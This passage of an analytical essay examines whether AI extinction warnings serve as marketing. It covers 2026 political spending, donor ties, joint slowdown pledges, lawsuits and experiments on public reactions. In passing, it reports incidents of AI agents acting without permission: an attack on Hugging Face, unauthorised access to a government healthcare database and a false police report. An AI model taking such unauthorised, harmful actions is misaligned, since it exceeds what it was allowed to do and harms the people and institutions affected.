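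Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because when a company pays for a group's research and education, other donors' money is free for campaigning.

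The two networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using Federal Election Commission records, put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

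Both sides grew more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the committees had struggled to turn spending into victories.

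AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White. Cryptocurrency companies, whose method the AI committees copied, spent about twice as much. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races went to supporting losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

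The official filings are incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog has accused it of breaking the FEC's disclosure rules. Non-profits that do political work often don't have to name their donors. The $79 million also excludes spending on state races, where Meta funded its own committees.

### Why opponents can still share an interest

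Anthropic's circle and the investors behind Leading the Future spent more than $20 million opposing each other in one Manhattan primary. Allies would be unlikely to do that, so the race is good evidence against a joint plan, at least between those two groups. It is weaker evidence that either side believes what it says about AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth nearly a trillion dollars, and $20 million is only about 0.002% of that. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked some 85% of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

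Two companies can also fight over rules while agreeing about how powerful AI is. Suppose they split a market worth $100 billion a year equally, and one wins a law that shifts 5% of the market to it. It now gets $55 billion and its rival gets $45 billion, so each had good reason to spend millions on that law. But if the public then becomes more convinced of AI's power and the market grows by 20%, the winner gets $66 billion and the loser gets $54 billion, which is more than the loser had before the fight. Both companies gain from a belief in AI's power, even if they never speak to each other.

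Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds together more than $180 million that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz gave to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It treats the whole sum as one effort by "Big AI" to drown out ordinary voters. That is a reasonable complaint about democracy, since a New Yorker who wanted Congress to discuss rents or jobs had to listen to billionaires argue about AI. But the donors wanted different laws, and the combined total hides this, although it is the most useful fact for judging doom warnings. Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't prove that it is sincere, since a company hoping to profit from regulation, like the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's theory, might have spent money to get the same laws.

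### Donors with a stake on both sides

Safety groups do have ties to AI companies, and most of them are public. Jaan Tallinn, who funds campaigners for a slowdown, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and had earlier invested in DeepMind. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. His foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), is the largest funder of work on AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange invested $500 million in Anthropic while his charitable fund was giving money to safety researchers.

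Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed in its grant announcement that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later married her and in 2025 went to work at Anthropic. Critics can cite these ties as evidence that the people who warn about AI, finance it and build it form a small circle.

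In these cases, the money mostly went from donors who already feared AI to the companies, whereas a company that wanted to manufacture alarm would pay people to spread it. The donors usually hoped to influence how the companies behaved. Their support gave the companies money and respectability, so Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that worried people sped up the race has some force. But that complaint is different from the accusation that companies hired worried people to sell a product.

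Some of the largest gifts have no connection with AI companies. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune by creating the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that it valued at about $665 million. The institute's entry in the European Union's lobbying register for the same year lists only a few million euros from Musk's foundation.

Staff also move between AI companies and safety groups. Evan Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, which now tests both companies' models. Such moves can give a regulator or a charity independent knowledge, but they also mean the people checking a company often have friends there and may want a job there later.

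A more awkward case arose during the fight over SB 1047. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety tools to AI developers. A law requiring safety work would probably have brought Gray Swan customers, the incentive Andrew Ng described a few months later. Hendrycks gave up his stake when critics pointed this out, which removed the conflict, though nobody can say whether he would have done so without the criticism.

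The overlap may grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and many of their colleagues are sympathetic to the causes that fund AI safety. A safety group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be polite about Anthropic and to want its shares to do well. This seems a more serious problem than any secret plan, because it requires no dishonesty. A group might criticise OpenAI this year and put off criticising Anthropic.

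Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has argued that safety groups and ordinary AI researchers face the same pressure from funders. A safety group must convince its funders that the danger is serious, and a researcher must convince theirs that the work will bring great benefits. Either would risk losing funding by telling a donor that AI may turn out to be moderately useful and moderately risky. This pressure explains why alarm and promotion both tend to exceed the evidence without anyone coordinating them. Because both sides face it, neither can use the other's funding as a decisive argument. That is a reason to discount both sides' claims a little and then look at the evidence each offers.

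### Joint commitments

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI that does AI research. The statement opens with the promise of "a dramatically better future", then warns that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

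The statement comes closer to the alleged coordination than anything The Daily Wire found around Jacob Coxon's resignation. Senior people at competing companies, all of whom profit from AI, agreed on a text that combined a promise and a warning. But they did so openly, under their own names, and asked for a policy that could restrain their employers. They also justified acting together on the grounds that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

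Their employers followed on 12 September. Within nine hours that day, the four biggest AI laboratories, which "rarely agree on anything", endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's essay came first, and there is no public evidence that the others had agreed on their replies beforehand. Four days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. David Sacks had made much the same objection.

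The most formal joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges signed with President Trump on 29 September, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

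The heads of Nvidia and Meta had played down the danger, yet their companies accepted the same terms as Anthropic, so signing the accord is not evidence that a company fears human extinction. The six companies do share an interest in showing that they can regulate themselves, especially when Congress might otherwise regulate them. Nicolas Kayser-Bril made the same complaint about the voluntary rules that European leaders praised in 2023. The accord fits his theory better than most events since then, though its outside audits go further than what companies offered in 2023.

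### The warnings come back as evidence

On 12 November, a week before Anthropic sold shares to the public, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop all of those six companies but Nvidia from developing new frontier models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

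Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a Californian law against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the public. It quotes the companies' leaders against them, citing Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of exaggerating, and write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

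These quotations help the plaintiffs because they suggest that the danger is real and that the companies knew about it. The complaint also lists incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including the attack on Hugging Face, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs are online-safety and consumer groups. Some of them worked on present harms long before the lawsuit, and they evidently regard talk of extinction as useful to their cause, although Emily Bender considers it a distraction.

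In one of the quoted warnings, issued two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and full disclosure protects them if investors later sue over losses, so a frightening sentence in a share prospectus is partly a legal precaution. The same sentence in an interview offers no such protection, and plaintiffs can quote it in a complaint.

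Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a second lawsuit, in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also says the case concerns coordinated slowdown efforts. If the users are right, the companies coordinated on how much to produce, not on how to frighten people. The two suits put conflicting pressure on the companies, because the first asks a court to make them stop and the second objects to their agreeing even to slow down.

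State lawsuits over harm to users now also seek limits on AI development. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the entire industry. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

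The plaintiffs may well lose, but even a small increase in the chance of an order to stop would be expensive. If public warnings made such an order more likely by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the order would wipe out a company worth $965 billion, the expected cost of the warnings would be:

0.001 × $965 billion ≈ $1 billion

That is about twelve times what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress. The tenth of a point is a guess and could be too high. Meta's leaders had warned much less than the other companies' leaders, and the strongest statement the complaint cites from Mark Zuckerberg is a mention of "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence. The plaintiffs sued Meta anyway, so staying quiet would not have kept Anthropic or OpenAI out of court.

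We also can't learn much from most of the quoted statements about what the speakers were willing to risk, because someone joking at a conference in 2015 would not have expected the joke to appear in a legal complaint eleven years later. The statements of 30 November are better evidence, because Amodei, Altman and Brockman published new warnings about losing control of AI 18 days after the non-profits had shown that the old ones could be used in such a complaint.

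## What warnings do to the public and to investors

The side-effect claim holds that doom warnings help to sell AI whatever anyone intends. Testing it requires evidence of how people behave after they hear that AI might kill everyone, rather than evidence about motives, because a warning could raise a share price or drive customers away whether or not it was sincere. Researchers know much more about how newspaper readers react than about how buyers or investors do.

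### The distraction argument

Critics who focus on the harm AI already does often argue that talk of extinction has the side effect of drawing money towards AI companies and attention away from that harm. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

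Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews in the press. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
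- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

They accept that the investment and the warnings came at the same time. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both excited investors and frightened people. Serazio points out that the 2023 letter asking for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but ChatGPT came before both.

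Their objection leaves the critics' case unproven but doesn't refute it. ChatGPT could explain most of the investment, and the warnings could still have added a little more. Separating the two effects would require a period when warnings increased but AI did not improve, and since 2022 warnings have increased and AI has improved almost continuously.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, gives a detailed account of how the warnings might have contributed to excitement about chatbots. He studied the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identifies four building blocks of the excitement, one of which is talk of an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. In his view, promoters cannot create hype alone because they need journalists and users to spread it. His study shows that frightening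 and hopeful stories circulated together, but his method can't show how much investors would have spent without the frightening ones. He also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to slow the technology down, alongside Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella.

Swoboda and colleagues have better evidence against the other three effects. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, so executives don't need to warn of extinction to be heard. Google took its image generator offline in February 2024 because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies can't make people ignore present faults by talking about the future. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes. They concede that there can be some trade-off, since removing bias from training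 data might do little to prevent extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

The side-effect claim depends only on the first of the four effects, that fear brings in money, so it could be true even if critics are wrong about distraction.

### Do extinction stories make people forget present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on individual readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

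The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

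The extinction headlines did frighten people a little. On a five-point scale, they raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen, but the results were mixed:

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
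|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 (first study) | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (second study), not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (second study), borderline after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, a 5% threshold would still produce about three or four apparent discoveries by chance:

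69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

The fall of 0.42 is the only real sign of distraction. After correction, its *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the fall did not appear again in the larger third study. In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers stop caring about discrimination or deepfakes, but they are weak evidence about institutions. A participant can give every harm a high rating, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly says the findings count against the idea that individuals are distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument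 is about European officials, so the experiments largely don't refute it.

In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how powerful they thought AI was and whether they supported rules for it. The first question is close to the subject of the side-effect claim, but the main text of their article does not report the results for either question.

### Does danger make AI look more useful?

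In Michael Serazio's version of the side-effect claim, people infer usefulness from danger. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested something close to this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), although they were mainly studying whether human-like descriptions of AI change people's opinions. To check whether reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks. The packet included the claim that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

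Participants answered questions before and after reading, and afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The Bayes factor for the change in views about society was about 147,000, meaning the answers were about that many times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not.

The researchers also asked whether AI would match or surpass doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer an AI doctor or teacher, and whether AI would replace human experts and human contact. Overall, people who had just read that AI might be as powerful as nuclear weapons were no more likely to think it would match or replace people at work. The combined data from these questions were seven times as probable if opinions had not changed as if they had.

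This is the most direct experimental evidence against Serazio's inference, but it comes from a small group of participants. Hou and colleagues compared the group's answers only with its own earlier answers, not with those of the 718 other participants, who had read neutral explanations of AI. The results for the individual questions about work were also inconclusive. A reader might decide that AI is extremely powerful without wanting it to treat patients, and an investor thinking about AI's value to companies could react differently.

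Other experiments have measured support for AI, trust in it or willingness to use it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. A single sentence is a weak test, and the experiment predates ChatGPT. Longer articles about risks to jobs, privacy and safety can move opinion further, including towards federal regulation.

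*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments, with 862 and 868 participants, that measured trust in AI and intention to use it. In the first, people who read an article stressing progress trusted AI more than people who read one stressing risk. In the second, participants read about AI and then talked to a chatbot, and the hopeful article indirectly improved their opinion of the chatbot by making them less afraid. A seller relying on fear would want the opposite results. But the risk version was about uncertainty and accountability, not extinction. There was also no neutral version, so hope may have raised trust or fear may have lowered it.

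Hearing the argument at length can be far more persuasive than reading a headline. At a Harvard event on extinction risk, 89 people answered the same survey before and after hearing Nate Soares and a discussion of his book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. If that is typical, a persuasive warning makes people want governments to act, but nobody asked these respondents whether they would also stop paying for ChatGPT.

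None of these experiments measured an actual purchase or investment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta came closest in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). They asked 2,142 Americans about their preference for appliances that use AI, but the messages they tested were about AI's effect on the environment. A better test would give extinction warnings to managers who buy software and then let them bid for real licences.

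### An alarmed public that distrusts the companies

By September 2026 most Americans took the danger seriously, though the figures depend on the question. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) pointed to a Politico poll on the odds of extinction, with a headline figure of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented that figure as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which does not necessarily mean they were afraid.

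Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has more detail. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. These two majorities must overlap, even if they overlap as little as possible:

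73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

So at least 47% of Americans were worried about human survival and also distrusted the people building AI. This is evidence against one step in the critics' account, that frightened people come to see the companies as the only competent guardians. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

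Pollsters do not seem to have asked people directly whether they think the warnings are marketing. Distrust doesn't quite show that they do, because a person can distrust Dario Amodei for building AI and still believe what he says about its dangers.

The polls also suggest that the September alarm had little effect on how people judged AI in their own lives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, little changed since March. Between the two surveys, Anthropic had withheld Mythos, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned. If signs of danger convinced ordinary people that AI was useful, the 34% should have grown. Some people may have become keener and others more hostile, but neither reaction was strong enough to change the overall result.

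Two days after Coxon's post, Axios reported that AI laboratories were "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and hatred of data centres, so they were not behaving as though fear had helped them. In their worst case, both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Axios also described a problem that Serazio's argument overlooks. Most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, so when companies said it would become vastly more powerful, the obvious response was to ask why they were racing to build it. The panic had begun before Coxon resigned, so the extinction warnings were not its only cause. The companies could also have been attracting investors even as they lost voters' support.

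### What share prices can and cannot show

Economists usually measure investors' reactions to news with an event study. They look at how a company's shares normally move with the market, often over a hundred or more trading days. They then use that pattern and the market's movement on the day of the news to estimate what the shares would have returned without the news. The actual return minus this estimate is the abnormal return.

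Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually rise by 0.05% on a day when the market is flat, and move 1.5% for every 1% that the market moves. On the day of a doom warning, the market falls 1% and the chipmaker falls 3%:

Expected return = 0.05% + 1.5 × (−1%) = −1.45%

Abnormal return = −3% − (−1.45%) = −1.55%

If the chipmaker's abnormal returns typically vary by about 2% from day to day, a fall of 1.55% is ordinary and doesn't show that the warning hurt the company. Economists normally look for a move of about 4%, or two standard deviations, before calling it a reaction. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $120 billion, so a warning could add or remove $100 billion of its value and nobody could detect it from that day's return alone.

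Averaging 16 warnings would cut the uncertainty to a quarter and make a typical reaction of about $30 billion detectable. But this works only if nothing else important tends to happen on those days, and with AI there is usually other important news.

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Nvidia's shares rose about 3% and the company was briefly worth more than $1 trillion for the first time. Nvidia's sales forecast is a far better explanation for the milestone than the statement. Six days earlier, the company had forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50% more than analysts expected, which lifted its shares by 24% in one day. Huang had also just announced new products in Taipei.

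Share prices in September 2026 are no easier to interpret. Coxon resigned on the Tuesday after Labor Day, so that day's prices also reflected three days of other news. Amodei called for a slowdown on a Saturday, when American markets were closed. By the close of trading on Monday, Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax and Altman had described the two AI threats that scared him most. Chip companies would suffer from a slowdown but benefit from a president who opposes strict rules. If Nvidia's shares had barely moved that Monday, investors might have ignored all the news, or two large reactions might have cancelled out.

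Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September, so investors could react only by trading shares in companies such as Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic but earn most of their money from other businesses. When Amodei and Altman published their November warnings, Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to show how their price normally moves.

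Private fundraising is even harder to connect with a warning, because investors can spend weeks or months negotiating a round before the company announces it. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, and in between it declared Mythos too dangerous for general release. The declaration may have impressed investors, but Anthropic's sales were also growing very quickly and Mythos was better than its predecessors. Both would have raised the company's value even if nobody had mentioned danger.

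Anthropic was able to sell shares to the public ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, so large investors were not frightened away. This fits the side-effect claim, but it also fits the possibility that investors care about sales and ignore talk of extinction. An event study can detect only a reaction to new information, and by 2026 professional investors had been hearing these warnings for years.

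### Warnings addressed to investors

Some warnings reach investors as risk factors, the passages of a legal filing in which a company tells its shareholders about serious dangers. These passages also cover ordinary problems and present harms. In 2018, for example, Microsoft told its shareholders that AI algorithms might be flawed and that data might be biased.

Anthropic's statement in November that a catastrophe might be too large for the insurance industry to cover is much more dramatic, but it's really about a catastrophe short of extinction, since insurance matters only if there are survivors to make claims and courts to hear them. The distinction affects what the warning should do to the share price. Extinction would wipe out a supermarket's shares along with an AI company's, whereas a catastrophe that killed thousands of people and left Anthropic with an uninsured bill would ruin Anthropic's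 shareholders but not the supermarket's. To use invented numbers, if investors saw a 5% chance of such a bill and thought it would wipe out the company, shares worth 100 without that risk would be worth 95.

The prospectus is therefore a poor example of fear used as advertising, unless investors also conclude from it that AI is more valuable than they had thought.

The notice OpenAI published in 2023 for investors in its for-profit arm fits the side-effect claim much better. OpenAI told them that they could lose all their money and that it might be wise to think of the investment as a donation, because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This is a warning about losses, but it also suggests that OpenAI might build something powerful enough to transform the economy. OpenAI went on to raise tens of billions of dollars, which shows that the notice did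 not deter investors, but not that it attracted them.

### Extinction and lost jobs as sales messages

Much of the plausible evidence that fear sells AI comes from warnings about jobs. Brian Merchant's early account of the sales pitch did not clearly separate these from warnings about extinction, though an employer learns very different things from the two.

Take an employer with 200 clerks who cost $60,000 a year each. If a seller says that AI would let 150 clerks do the same work, and the employer believes it, the software is worth up to $3 million a year:

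50 × $60,000 = $3 million

If the employer hears instead that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that figure doesn't help them work out which tasks the software can do, how many clerks it could replace or whether it makes mistakes. One firm's purchase would also have almost no effect on the risk, so even an employer who believed the warning would have little selfish reason to buy or reject the software because of it.

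On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* published Hinton's warnings about AI and his reasons for leaving Google. The same day, Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, told Bloomberg that AI could replace about 7,800 of the company's back-office jobs within five years. Eight days later IBM launched watsonx, a set of AI products for businesses. Potential customers could use Krishna's forecast to estimate roughly what proportion of their own office work the technology might do, but they couldn't get such an estimate from Hinton's warnings.

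Investors also respond to news about what AI can replace. On the evening of 1 May, Chegg, a company that sells homework help, said that ChatGPT was hurting its ability to attract new customers. Its shares lost nearly half their value the next day. Chegg published its quarterly results at the same time, so this case doesn't fully isolate the effect of the news either, but the fall was far outside the normal range, and the company itself had pointed to ChatGPT. No extinction warning has produced a market reaction nearly as easy to identify.

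Speakers often mix the two messages. A long essay on superintelligence may say that AI will do most office work and may also escape human control. A manager could buy the software because of the first claim and remember the second. Frightening essays can help sell AI in this way, as critics say, but a seller could drop the paragraphs about extinction and keep the ones about office work. The experiment by Hou and colleagues also suggests that reading about catastrophe doesn't by itself persuade people that AI will replace professionals.

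Warnings about jobs may appeal to employers, but they also carry a political risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

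Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages, not defending AI companies. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction message could come last and still persuade many people. The reaction to Coxon eleven months later suggests they underestimated that message, although his audience was already angry about data centres by then. Still, if their ranking is roughly right, the forecast that gives employers the clearest reason to buy AI is also the most likely to make voters demand limits on it.
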